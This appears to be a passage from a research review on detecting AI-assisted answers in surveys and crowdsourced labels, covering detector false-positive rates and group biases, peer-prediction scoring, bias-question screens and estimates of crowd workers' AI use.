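A false positive rate measured on one kind of human text may not hold for another. Pangram's own figures, in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, range from 0.0% for film scripts and political speeches to 0.23% for recipes, which follow a fixed pattern. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used an open Pangram model with a threshold that flagged 1% of human benchmark texts. Among web pages that the study counted as human, the model flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. The errors clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates caused many of them. Survey answers have no page templates, but asking everyone to begin or organise their answer in the same way might have a similar effect.

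### Is flagging an AI-edited answer an error?

Detectors also flag many texts that a person wrote and a model then edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested this by having a model improve the prose of published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The paper treats these flags as a kind of false positive, because people had done the research and written the original text.

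The instructions asked the model to rewrite the abstracts with at least some changes, so it did more than correct spelling. Pangram had flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013–15, so when it flagged rewritten versions, it was evidently responding to words the model had added. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that "notably" was 27 times as frequent in AI-edited text as in human text. A text in which a model chose many of the words is contaminated, and a study of people's language should exclude it.

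Rajendhran and colleagues report that Pangram 4 flagged 54.6% of human essays after a model had made only minor corrections to them. These flags may correctly indicate that a model was involved, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude from them that the model wrote the whole essay or that the views aren't the author's.

In a study of opinions, deleting answers flagged as AI-written can create selection bias even if the detector has no false positives. If a tenth of participants polish their own answers with a chatbot and the detector flags 70% of them, the study loses 7% of its genuine opinions, which could shift a percentage by up to seven points. The people removed are probably not typical, since the AI users in Zulkey's report most often said they needed help expressing their thoughts.

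Some detectors have a third label for partly AI-written text, which would let a researcher treat polished answers separately, but it seems less reliable than the "AI" label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), a study of university applications, found that Pangram and GPTZero had very low false positive rates for "AI". Pangram's rate was much higher when "mixed" also counted as AI, and GPTZero's rose about tenfold when the researchers included its lower-confidence verdicts.

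### Differences between groups of writers

Filtering with a detector that flags some groups more than others changes who remains in the data. In the best-known test, from 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on English-exam essays by non-native speakers. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), the detectors wrongly classified more than half of these essays as AI-written, but almost none of the essays by American eighth-graders. The essays that all seven flagged were especially predictable, probably because the writers had a smaller vocabulary. A filter that wrongly flags a group this often would reduce it from 10% of the honest participants to about 5%.

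Later results depend heavily on the detector. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 open detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. At default settings, Binoculars flagged practically none of the manuscripts, while four simple predictability scores flagged nearly all of them. The median manuscript was 950 words long, so Binoculars might do worse on shorter texts such as survey answers.

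Park and colleagues also tested versions of the essays that native speakers had professionally edited. Comparing the original and edited versions holds the author and topic constant, unlike the comparison of exam essays with school essays. After editing, the false positive rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6% for the detector Fast-DetectGPT but fell from 16.7% to 7.6% for another detector, MAGE. More polished English can therefore make a false positive more or less likely, depending on the detector.

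*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) compared four open detectors across 41 groups of texts. Desklib, the most accurate on student essays, wrongly flagged 23% of those by English learners and 15% of those by other students. It flagged Black and White students' essays almost equally often (13% and 14%). For short posts and messages, the rates were 80% in African American English, 74% in Singaporean English and 65% in standard American English. These collections differ in more than dialect, and the high rate even for standard English suggests that the texts' shortness causes many of the errors. Basu and colleagues work for the company that makes the writing assistant Grammarly, which has an interest in how people regard AI detectors.

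In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran an old OpenAI detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of those from general forums. When they cut all posts to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though some of the posts may have been AI-written. If a group made up 10% of the writers, deleting the flagged posts would reduce its share to 9.96%. That change is too small to matter for a baseline, but the difference in flag rates matters much more for someone accused of cheating because of such a flag.

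### Human readers

Many researchers rely on their own judgement to identify AI text, but most readers are bad at this. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people rated news texts and gave human and AI ones nearly the same scores. A review, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), includes a test in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and mistook 36% of human texts for AI.

People who often write with language models can do far better. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to judge articles of up to 1,000 words, half of them AI-written. Four readers who rarely used models, or never used them for writing, confidently mistook about half of the human articles for AI. The majority vote of five others who often wrote with models was wrong on one of 300 articles, an AI article that they took for human.

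The experts recognised words and formulas that models overuse. The other readers were suspicious of any unusual word and of a neutral tone, which many people use when writing for a stranger. When the researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues cite an AI-like style as grounds for suspicion, the reliability of their judgment depends heavily on which kind of reader they resemble.

One expert wrongly flagged 12% of the human articles, and another caught only 59% of the AI ones, so a single experienced researcher reading through a dataset can't replace the five-reader vote. At $2 per reader, the vote costs $10 per text, which is more than many annotations cost to collect. The vote wrongly flagged none of the 150 human articles, but its true false positive rate could still be as high as 2%.

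Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, used answers written for an online study, which are closer to annotations. Readers correctly told human answers from AI answers 76% of the time. If that rate applied equally to both kinds, and a tenth of the answers were AI-written, about three-quarters of the answers the readers flagged would have been written by people. The models and detectors are long out of date, but newer models are unlikely to have made the readers' task easier.

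### When a low false positive rate is enough

Deleting 1% of honest people can shift a percentage among them by at most one point, which is less than the standard error of a percentage near 40% in a sample of 1,000. Pangram's false-positive rate on the old abstracts was 0.02%, which limits the shift to 0.02 points. Binoculars had a rate of 29% on ten-token texts when its threshold was set on longer texts, and a limit of 29 points is too high to be useful.

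When a detector has almost no false positives, most of the remaining error comes from the AI answers it misses. In the earlier invented survey, 40% of unaided people gave the model's answer, but AI use raised the share in the raw data to 51%. If a detector removes half of the AI-written answers, regardless of content, and almost no honest ones, the share falls to 46.1%. If it misses four in five, as Pangram did with Muse-Glimmer, the share is 49.2%. Both results are closer to the true 40% than the raw share is. The similarity filter overshot, lowering the share to 29.8%.

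A low overall false positive rate can still hide a large effect on a small group. If all the false positives fell on a group that makes up 1% of the honest participants, an overall rate of 0.1% would remove a tenth of that group. The same applies to rare answers. A study that compares small groups therefore needs the false positive rate for each group, measured on answers as short as the ones it collects.

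## Multiple-choice labels and agreement with a model

Multiple-choice labels contain no text for a detector to examine, so the main clue in the answers themselves is how often a worker agrees with a model. This clue is weak on its own but more useful when the researcher also looks at how workers agree with one another.

### Why matching the model is weak evidence

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean compared models with people who followed the same instructions. They chose one yes-or-no question from each of 14 political science studies, such as whether a text was about gun control, and drew 100 texts per study. Thirteen models labelled the texts, as did the three researchers, doctoral students in political science who worked separately and didn't discuss difficult cases. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect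 agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In the seven studies where the coders agreed most, their average alpha with one another was 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, averaged between 0.47 and 0.64 with the coders. In the other seven studies, the coders averaged 0.28 with one another and the same models averaged 0.29 to 0.44 with them, so a coder agreed slightly more with a typical model than with another coder.

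The team also recruited 165 crowd workers, each of whom labelled 20 texts from one study. Ten were texts on which the models had agreed most, and ten were texts on which they had agreed least. For two of the studies, Nakamura and colleagues report how often different pairs of annotators chose the same label:

| Pair | Texts on which models agreed | Texts on which models disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Two coders | 93.3% | 60.0% |
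| A coder and a model | 95.9% | 58.2% |
| Two crowd workers | 60.4% | 65.6% |
| A crowd worker and a model | 68.3% | 56.6% |

A filter that removed people for matching the models on the clearer texts would remove the coders far more often than typical crowd workers. If each match is independent, someone who matches a model 95.9% of the time will match it on all of 20 such texts in 43% of cases, while someone who matches it 68.3% of the time will do so in about one case in 2,000. A perfect match is therefore strong grounds for suspecting an average worker of using a model, but a careful worker could easily produce one unaided, and the researcher doesn't know in advance which kind of worker produced it.

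The crowd workers' low match rate also suggests that few of them used AI. The team had disabled copying and pasting, added a hidden field that only bots would fill in, and used a CAPTCHA. If many had still consulted a recent model, their labels on the clearer texts should have matched the models' more often.

Clearer instructions bring honest workers' labels closer to the model's, so a filter that counts matches will wrongly flag more of these workers. In one study the coders' alpha was only about 0.27, so the team rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. The coders' alpha rose to 0.64, and several models reached 0.54 to 0.64 with them. Workers also match the model more often if the interface shows them its labels, as in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*.

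People disagree so much on matters of taste that measuring their agreement doesn't reveal a model's ratings among theirs. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He and colleagues replaced one person at a time with GPT-4o mini in a group of 19 who had rated films. The group's alpha stayed at 0.199, and even random ratings only lowered it to 0.164. When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, alpha went from 0.098 to 0.100, but it varied too much to rule out a meaningful difference. The model's ratings differed visibly in one way in that task, as it kept to the middle of the scale and avoided calling statements true or false.

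An early experiment had already shown that a common quality check, dropping participants whose ratings correlate poorly with the group average, can miss AI ratings. Heyman and Heyman (2023), in *The impact of ChatGPT on human data collection*, used psychology students' ratings of how typical items are of a category, such as how typical an apple is of fruit, with 28 raters per category. They asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for the same ratings and correlated each rater's answers with the group average. ChatGPT's correlation was the lowest for birds, the highest for musical instruments and slightly below average overall, so the check would rarely have caught it.

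Heyman and Heyman also asked ChatGPT for the ratings again a few days later. The two sets had an average correlation of about 0.85, similar to what earlier research had found for people tested a day apart. A researcher therefore can't expect a cheater's ratings to be identical to the ones the same chatbot gives the researcher.

### Patterns across several scores

*Who's Your Judge?* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether model-generated scores can be distinguished from human ones using the scores alone. One baseline detector had a model score the same items and classified the original scores by how close they were to the model's. Its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, on two collections of ratings of chatbot answers. The baseline used one small model, while the scores to be detected came from many models, so it might do better against a worker who used that same model.

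Classifiers trained on both human and model scores told the two apart much better when each item had several scores, such as one for helpfulness and one for coherence. Given four judgments by the same judge, one such classifier had an AUROC of 0.996 for ratings of chatbot answers and 0.994 for scores from a scientific conference. With only one score or ranking per item, its AUROC fell to 0.65 and 0.57. Models evidently distribute or combine their scores differently from people, which is hard to detect from a single score.

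For tasks with a single score, Li and colleagues built a detector that also uses features of the rated text, such as its length, because models tend to favour long and polished answers. A person who likes long answers would therefore be more likely to be flagged. In a study of which answers people prefer, removing these people would bias the main result.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares models with 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 questions about their attitudes, engagement and performance at work. The models reproduced the direction of the relationships that theory predicts, but their answers were too coherent and varied too little. A filter for excessive coherence would remove people with unusually consistent attitudes, whatever their opinions, and so make people in general look less consistent than they are.

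### Agreement beyond the model's label

Peer prediction methods score a worker by how well their answers predict other workers' answers, so the researcher needs no answer key. Counting agreements doesn't work, because if only 5% of comments are toxic, a worker who marks every comment "not toxic" without reading it will still agree with the other workers nearly all the time.

A method called correlated agreement solves this by measuring how often two workers agree on the same question and subtracting how often their answers to different questions agree. Someone who always gives the same label agrees equally often in both comparisons and scores zero. But two workers who copy from the same model agree more often on the same question than on different ones, just as two diligent workers do, so they can also get high scores.

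Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, removed this advantage by comparing only questions to which the model gives the same label. Their method, conditioned correlated agreement, works as follows:

1. The researcher has a model label the questions and groups them by its label.
2. For each question that a worker answered, the researcher picks at random another worker who answered it, and adds 1 if the two labels agree.
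3. The researcher then picks a different question from the same group that the second worker answered, and subtracts 1 if the first worker's original label agrees with the second worker's label there.
4. The researcher averages the results within each group and then across the groups, giving larger groups more weight.

With two possible labels, agreeing means giving the same one. With more, the method learns from the data which labels go together. Labels h and l count as agreeing in group k if they occur together on the same question more often than chance would produce:

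P(h, l | k) − P(h | k) × P(l | k) > 0

On a five-point scale, "slightly better" and "clearly better" might therefore count as agreeing.

Suppose a model labels comments 1 to 4 toxic (T) and comments 5 to 8 not toxic (N). Gita, who works carefully, is the only other worker available for comparison. The table gives three workers' scores when each is compared with her, averaged over every possible choice of question in step 3.

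| Worker | Comments 1–4 | Comments 5–8 | Matches with the model | Score ignoring the model | Conditioned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gita, for comparison | T T T N | N N N T | 6 of 8 | | |
| Dara, careful | T T T N | N N N N | 7 of 8 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Eli, copies the model | T T T T | N N N N | 8 of 8 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Finn, careful, with unusual views | N T T T | T N N N | 6 of 8 | 0 | −0.17 |

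On comments 1 to 4, Dara always gives the same label as Gita. Dara's label for one of these comments matches Gita's label for another half the time, so Dara scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in this group. On comments 5 to 8, both rates are 75%, so she scores zero. The groups are the same size, so her total is the average, 0.25. Eli agrees with Gita on 75% of the comments in each group, but his labels also match hers for different comments in the group 75% of the time, so his total is zero.

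Dara matches the model on seven of the eight comments, but these matches don't lower her score. She earns her score on comment 4, where she and Gita both differ from the model. A similarity filter would have ranked her as more suspicious than Finn and only slightly less suspicious than Eli.

For two labels, the score over many questions has a simple form. Let X and Y be the labels of the worker and a random colleague, coded as 0 and 1, and let Z be the model's label. Then

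expected score = P(Z = 0) × 2 Cov(X, Y | Z = 0) + P(Z = 1) × 2 Cov(X, Y | Z = 1)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two people tend to give the label 1 on the same questions. The model gives the same label to every question within a group, so a worker can get a positive score only by disagreeing with the model on the same questions as other people do.

The formula also shows why the method will often miss partial AI use. If a worker copies the model on a random fifth of the questions and answers the rest honestly, their expected score falls by about a fifth at most, which is probably less than the variation among honest workers' scores.

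### The assumptions and how they fared

Zhang, Pang and colleagues prove two guarantees for the method. Under the stronger one, no way of using a model can earn noticeably more than honest work. This guarantee requires that a cheater's label add almost no information about the true answer once the researcher knows their own model's label. It also requires that, given the true answer and the researcher's model label, one cheater's label add almost no information about another's.

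The weaker guarantee covers only simple cheating, in which a worker copies the model or answers at random on some or all questions. It requires that, after accounting for the researcher's model label, two honest workers' answers have more in common than those of two cheaters or of a cheater and an honest worker.

The team tested these assumptions on existing human labels. Mechanical Turk workers had judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, and Prolific workers had compared pairs of chatbot answers for 10,461 questions. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, labelled every question three times. One run served as the researcher's labels, and the other two served as the labels of two cheaters.

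The assumptions behind the stronger guarantee generally failed because two runs of a model were still related after controlling for a third. A single run is a noisy record of the labels a model tends to give. If a model labels a set of comments toxic in one run, it would label some of them toxic every time and others only about half the time, so two further runs will still tend to agree on which of these comments are toxic.

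This leaves room for more elaborate strategies. A worker could read each comment, also ask a chatbot, and label the comment "toxic" if either answer is "toxic". Zhang, Pang and colleagues constructed a case in which two workers who do this outscore two honest ones. Such workers have at least read the comments, but their labels are no longer purely human.

When the researcher and the cheaters used the same model, the assumption behind the weaker guarantee held except for GPT-4 on the comparisons of chatbot answers. There, two GPT-4 runs still scored 0.256 on a measure of shared information that is zero for unrelated labels, while two people scored 0.225. On the hatefulness labels, the scores were 0.029 for GPT-4 and 0.165 for people. If most workers on the comparison task copied from GPT-4, they could therefore outscore honest workers.

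When the researcher's model differed from the one the cheaters used, more of the cheaters' agreement with people remained. The team's remedy is to calculate a worker's score with each likely model and keep the lowest. But each added model gives an honest worker another chance of a low score, much as each added reference answer does in a similarity filter.

### Simulated cheaters

Nobody knew which of the original workers had cheated, so Zhang, Pang and colleagues treated them all as honest and replaced some of them with simulated cheaters. Up to a fifth of the workers copied GPT-4, up to a fifth answered at random, and up to a fifth gave the most common label 90% of the time. The table shows the average AUROC for distinguishing all these cheaters from the original workers.

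| Labels | Conditioned correlated agreement | Correlated agreement, ignoring the model | Counting only agreement that differs from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Offensiveness | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Toxicity | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Preferences between chatbot answers | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

For the three kinds of labels on social media comments, conditioning on the model raised the AUROC by only 0.01 or 0.02. One reason is that, on average, only about a third of the cheaters in these tests used a model, and the older method already caught the others. The gain was large for preferences. The 10th-percentile AUROC across those simulations was 0.43 for the older method, which is worse than guessing, and 0.77 for the conditioned method.

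The weaker assumption failed for GPT-4 on this same dataset. It failed for pairs of cheaters, but at most a fifth of the workers copied GPT-4, so the method mostly compared cheaters with workers who had not copied it.

The cruder score in the last column gives a worker credit for agreeing with a colleague only where both differ from the model. This rewards people for departing from the model at random. In the invented example, Dara and Gita both depart from the model on the same one of the eight comments, so Dara scores 0.125. Someone who flips a coin would match one of Gita's two departures on average, and so would also average 0.125. The conditioned score subtracts chance agreement, so the coin-flipper averages zero.

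When the simulated cheaters used GPT-3.5, the cruder score's AUROC was 0.48 for offensiveness and 0.47 for toxicity. The conditioned method reached 0.83 and 0.78 on the same tests, and between 0.78 and 0.93 across all the tests with models other than GPT-4. An older algorithm, which estimates the true labels and each worker's error rate together, did better than the conditioned method on the preference data with three of the five models. Zhang, Pang and colleagues note that such methods work well when cheaters are few or use different models, because the cheaters' answers then differ from most other workers' answers.

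An AUROC of 0.85 still leaves many mistakes. Suppose the scores of honest workers and cheaters follow normal distributions with the same spread. A threshold that wrongly flags 5% of honest workers would catch about 43% of the cheaters. If one worker in ten cheats, about half of those flagged would be honest.

The team also tried a version for written answers, using reviews of 500 conference papers. GPT-4 turned each review into 19 numbers that record whether it praised, criticised or ignored aspects such as novelty and clarity. If a is this list for one reviewer and u is the model's own list, scaled to length 1, the part of the review that the model's doesn't account for is

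a′ = a − (a · u) u

The score is the cosine similarity between what remains of two reviewers' lists. This score separated cheaters from reviewers better than comparing the full lists did. The team also tested a plain similarity filter, which penalised reviewers only for giving answers similar to the model's. Its results varied widely with how many other reviewers answered at random.

### Honest workers with low scores

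A worker who agrees with the model on every question gets zero, even if they read every comment. Their answers are identical to those of someone who copied the model, so no method that uses only the answers can tell the two apart. Few people will match a model completely on many questions of varying difficulty, but complete matches will be common when the questions are easy.

The agreement rates from Nakamura and colleagues give a rough idea of how much signal the method can use, meaning agreement between workers beyond what their agreement with a model predicts. On the clearer texts, a crowd worker matched a model 68.3% of the time. If two workers had nothing in common beyond this, they would agree with each other on 0.683² + 0.317² = 57% of the texts. They actually agreed on 60%, about 4 points more than predicted. On the texts that divided the models, the same calculation predicts 51%,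 and the workers agreed on 66%, about 15 points more. A researcher who uses this kind of score should therefore include difficult items and shouldn't exclude anyone over labels on easy ones.

People with unusual views get the lowest scores. Finn disagrees with the model as often as Gita does, but on different comments, and he scores lower than the worker who copied everything. A person who belongs to a group often insulted online may recognise slurs that the model and most other workers miss. If few other workers share that knowledge, this person's labels will score much like random ones. Deleting low scorers would then make people seem to agree more than they do, so the filter fails the condition of being unrelated to what the study measures.

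A worker can also miss out on credit by being right when most people are wrong. If the model answers a question correctly but most workers share a misconception, those workers get credit for agreeing with one another against the model, and the worker who knows the answer gets none. Zhang, Pang and colleagues accept that their method may reward the wrong agreement if models become much better than people at a task, and they intend it for subjective questions or those where human experts set the standard. On the political texts, current models already agree with the coders more than crowd workers do, so this limit may apply to much ordinary labelling work.

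### Looking for human biases

Another approach adds questions to the survey to check whether a person is answering it. *Just Be Human*, by Dgani, Geva and Goldstein, takes its 11 questions from research on cognitive biases, the systematic ways in which human judgment departs from logic or statistics. One asks whether a large or a small hospital records more days on which over 60% of the babies born are boys. The small one does, because percentages vary more in small samples, but many people say there is no difference. Other questions mention the number 65 before asking people to guess what percentage of United Nations members are African countries, or ask them to choose between two programmes against a disease.

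They trained a standard classifier on answers from the 914 Prolific participants left after exclusions and from 12 models and a system designed to impersonate survey participants. To imitate the arrival of a new model, they left one model or system out of training at a time and tested the classifier on it. The AUROC was 0.993 on average and 0.983 for the impersonation system. Using only the three most informative questions gave the same average.

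At the threshold that caught 95% of the AI answers, the classifier wrongly flagged 1.3% of the people, or about 12 of the 914. With three questions, the rate was 1.9%. In a test on three recent models that left out all earlier models from the same company, the rate was 2.6% with all 11 questions. These thresholds depend on the scores of the model under test, which a researcher wouldn't have if the model were unknown.

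People who reason well may lack the usual biases and therefore look like models. The classifier learns which answers models give, not which answers are right, and some questions have no right answer, such as whether a university should cut salaries or raise fees. One question asks how many committees of two can be formed from ten people. Current models presumably calculate the correct answer, 45, while many people guess. Someone who calculates 45, chooses the small hospital and prefers a certain loss of $800 to an 85% chance of losing $1,000 may well move closer to the models on all three questions.

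Dgani and colleagues don't break down the false positives by reasoning ability, so the size of this effect is unknown, but the overall false-positive rate limits it. If a tenth of the participants reason unusually well and all the false positives fell on them, the classifier would remove 13% of that group. Across the whole sample, no percentage can shift by more than 1.3 points, which is acceptable in most opinion surveys. But the classifier is poorly suited to screening participants for a study of reasoning, where it could make people look more biased than they are. Researchers could measure the effect by giving participants a separate reasoning test and comparing the scores of flagged and unflagged participants.

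Tests that look for unusually good performance are riskier. Heyman and Heyman suggested adding questions on which ChatGPT does much better than people, which would by design flag the most knowledgeable participants. *Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025) reports that models playing people from different backgrounds give plausible opinions but fail to imitate human limits on problems from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher when playing people of low social status than when playing people of high status, the reverse of the human pattern. A researcher who treated this reversal as a sign of AI would suspect participants from poor families because they did well.

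The bias questions would also miss a worker who answers the 11 short questions personally and then pastes the comments to be labelled into a chatbot, though they would catch an AI agent that completes the whole survey.

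## Estimates of how many workers use AI

Whether a filter does more good than harm depends on how many workers use AI. Published estimates range from under 0.1% to 46%, partly because some studies counted people who had ever asked a chatbot for help, while others counted single answers that a model wrote or whole surveys that software filled in.

### Summaries on Mechanical Turk, June 2023

For *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 per summary to condense medical abstracts to about 100 words. The workers did this around 1 June 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out. The task came from a 2019 paper on how information gets lost as people pass it on, so the researchers already had human summaries of the same 16 abstracts from before ChatGPT.

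The researchers first tried GPTZero, but it recognised only six of ten ChatGPT summaries, so they trained a classifier for this one task. They used the 16 abstracts and 128 of the old summaries as human examples. To get AI examples, they gave ChatGPT the workers' instructions and collected 20 summaries of each abstract. The classifier correctly labelled 99% of the summaries held back from training. When they held back four abstracts and all their summaries, it still labelled 97% correctly.

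They then ran the classifier on 46 new summaries by 44 workers. It gave 21 summaries (46%) a probability above 50% of being AI-written, and 15 (33%) a probability above 98%. The published range of 33–46% comes from these two thresholds. Because the sample is small, the uncertainty is much wider than that range, and the two 95% confidence intervals together run from 20% to 61%.

A script on the page also recorded keystrokes and pasting, which the classifier didn't use. Workers typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five human-written. All 15 summaries that it flagged as AI-written at the stricter threshold involved pasting, but so did 26 of the 31 that it labeled human-written, since many workers pasted phrases from the abstract and rearranged them. Veselovsky and colleagues therefore measured the longest stretch of text that each pasted summary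 shared with its abstract. In 13 summaries, this was less than a tenth of the abstract's length, so the pasted text probably came from somewhere else. The classifier flagged ten of these 13.

Both checks support the estimate only weakly. If the classifier wrongly flagged 45% of human summaries, it would still label five human summaries in a row correctly about one time in 20. The overlap check isn't fully independent of the classifier, because the classifier's examples of human writing included the abstracts. It would therefore tend to label a summary with long passages from an abstract as human, whatever else the worker had pasted in.

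### The follow-up on Prolific, July 2023

A larger team repeated the task with 168 workers on Prolific on 3 July 2023. The study, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, appeared as a preprint that year and in the magazine *Communications of the ACM* in February 2025. (The magazine gives the sample as both 161 and 168, but only 168 fits the published percentages.) The new classifier was trained on more summaries, 724 by humans and 1,440 by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

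The classifier gave 33.3% of the summaries a probability above 50% of being AI-written. Averaging the probabilities gave an estimate of 35.2%, and a correction for the classifier's errors gave 35.4%. GPTZero, which was not trained on these abstracts, gave an estimate of 28.5%. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries whose writers had copied and pasted, and 9% of the others.

The common claim that about a third of crowd workers use AI comes from these two studies. They were careful, but they describe one task in the summer of 2023. That task suits a model unusually well, so the rate for most other tasks was probably lower even then. Chatbots have since become much better and more popular, and workers no longer need to copy text into them because a chatbot can read the screen. The true rate could now be higher or lower than a third. The magazine article dates from 2025, so readers can easily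 mistake the figure for a recent one. Rilla and colleagues cite it as recent work in their November 2025 paper.

*Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026) is an ongoing registered trial with about 3,000 Prolific workers. It runs until the end of December 2026 and uses three methods to detect AI use.

### Correcting a count for the classifier's errors

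A classifier that flags a third of the summaries has not shown that AI wrote a third of them. Let p be the true share of AI summaries, a the false positive rate and b the false negative rate. The classifier flags a of the human summaries and 1 − b of the AI ones, so

share flagged = a(1 − p) + (1 − b)p = a + (1 − a − b)p

Solving for p gives

p = (share flagged − a) / (1 − a − b)

If the classifier never flags a human summary and misses 6% of the AI ones, then p, the share of summaries written by AI, is the flagged share divided by the detection rate. That is 0.333/0.94, or about 35%, which is close to the published correction.

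The formula depends on two error rates, which the researchers estimated on the same data they had used to train the classifier. Classifiers usually do worse on new data. This one flagged 9% of the summaries by workers who hadn't copied and pasted. Some of these workers may have retyped a chatbot's text, but if all these flags were mistakes, and the classifier erred equally often on everyone else's human-written summaries, a would be 9%. With b still at 6%, the estimate would be (0.333 − 0.09)/0.85, or 28.6%, so AI use would still be common.

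An uncorrected count can be roughly right when AI use is widespread, but the same error rates would make it far too high when AI use is rare. If only 1% of the summaries came from AI, the classifier would flag 9.85% of them, about ten times the true share. It would flag 9% if none did, so a researcher would need thousands of summaries and an almost exact figure for the false positive rate to tell the two cases apart.

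### Asking workers not to use AI

On 23 July 2023 the same group randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to nine versions of the task. The researchers directly asked some workers not to use ChatGPT or other AI and warned that they would monitor them. They asked others only to use their own words. For some workers, they also made AI harder to use by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copying and pasting. Afterwards they asked all the workers whether they had used AI, and promised to pay them regardless of their answer.

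Besides the classifier and the workers' own reports, the researchers used two signs that rarely occur without AI. One was finishing faster than a person can read and type. The other was pasting text that ended in four blank lines, which ChatGPT's website added when people copied from it in a certain way. The table gives the estimated share of AI users in six of the nine groups, which had about 80 workers each.

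| Version of the task | Classifier | Workers' own reports | Speed or blank lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request, no obstacle | 27.6% | 15.8% | 10.9% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 3.0% | 7.1% |
| Abstract as an image | 21.5% | 10.4% | 2.6% |
| Copying and pasting disabled | 24.1% | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Direct request and image | 15.9% | 6.6% | 4.0% |
| Direct request, copying and pasting disabled | 15.8% | 9.1% | 0% |

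By the classifier's estimate, a direct request combined with either obstacle cut AI use by about two-fifths. The milder request to use one's own words had no clear effect. Such estimates vary, and the same classifier and averaging method had produced 35.2% three weeks before the figure in the first row. Chance could explain that difference.

A direct request on its own seems to have affected whether workers admitted using AI more than whether they used it. Self-reported use fell from 15.8% to 3.0%, while the classifier's estimate barely changed. Of the 31 workers whose speed or blank lines suggested AI use, only 11 admitted it. Disabling pasting also removed this evidence, because workers who can't paste don't leave ChatGPT's blank lines behind, and retyping an answer takes time. The zero in the last row therefore doesn't show that workers had stopped using AI.

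Workers who saw the request kept about 6% fewer of the keywords that carry an abstract's essential information, perhaps because they avoided quoting the abstract.

### Good answers that resemble one another

The summaries that the classifier flagged as AI-written kept 40.1% of the keywords, compared with 31.2% for those it classified as human-written. The researchers found a similar gap when they identified AI users by the workers' own reports or by speed and blank lines. If a third of the summaries in a study came from AI, leaving them in would raise the average from 31.2% to 34.2% and make people look better at the task than they are.

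The flagged summaries were also more alike. On a measure of how many words two summaries of the same abstract share in the same order, flagged summaries scored 45.6% and the others 27.1%. Part of this gap is circular, because the classifier selects texts for the features that ChatGPT's summaries have in common. The gap is probably too large to be only an artefact, but the published figures aren't enough to tell how much of it is.

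Removing the AI users would also leave an older sample. The estimated probability of AI use fell by 0.18 percentage points with each year of age, or about seven points between ages 25 and 65.

### People who have ever used AI

Many later papers support the figure of a third by citing a survey in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), in which 34% of research participants said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. Zulkey describes the same survey, of around 800 Prolific users. The participants had little reason to hide their AI use, since the researchers promised that admitting it wouldn't affect their access to future studies.

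The 34% reported by Zhang, Xu and Alvero is the share of participants who had ever used AI, not the share of answers written with it. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, 40% of the participants had taken seven or more surveys in the previous 24 hours. Someone who takes seven surveys a day and once asked ChatGPT to improve a sentence counts as much towards the 34% as someone who pastes in every answer from ChatGPT.

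The 34% could be consistent with the ChatGPT histories that Sehgal and colleagues examined, in which about 1% of submissions involved AI help. If a third of workers use AI, each in 3% of their submissions, then 1% of all submissions involve AI. A researcher deciding whether to filter needs to know the share of submissions that involve AI, preferably for tasks like their own. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use in text-rich crowd work at close to a third, which may be right for those tasks but is weak evidence about AI use in a survey of ratings.

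### A pilot study in which 45% copied or pasted

The highest recent figure comes from Rilla and colleagues' laboratory at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In the introduction to their paper on contamination, they report "evidently LLM-mediated responses in up to 45% of submissions". This number seems to come from a pilot study on Prolific, described in a box later in the paper. The team recorded copying and pasting on a page with an open question, and 45% of participants did one or both. Some of these participants' answers were obviously a chatbot's, but the team doesn't report how many.

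The journal version, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), corrects the introduction to say that 45% of participants tried to copy or paste. This is a much weaker claim, since people also copy and paste for other reasons. On Mechanical Turk in 2023, 89% of the summaries involved pasting, about twice the highest estimate of AI use.

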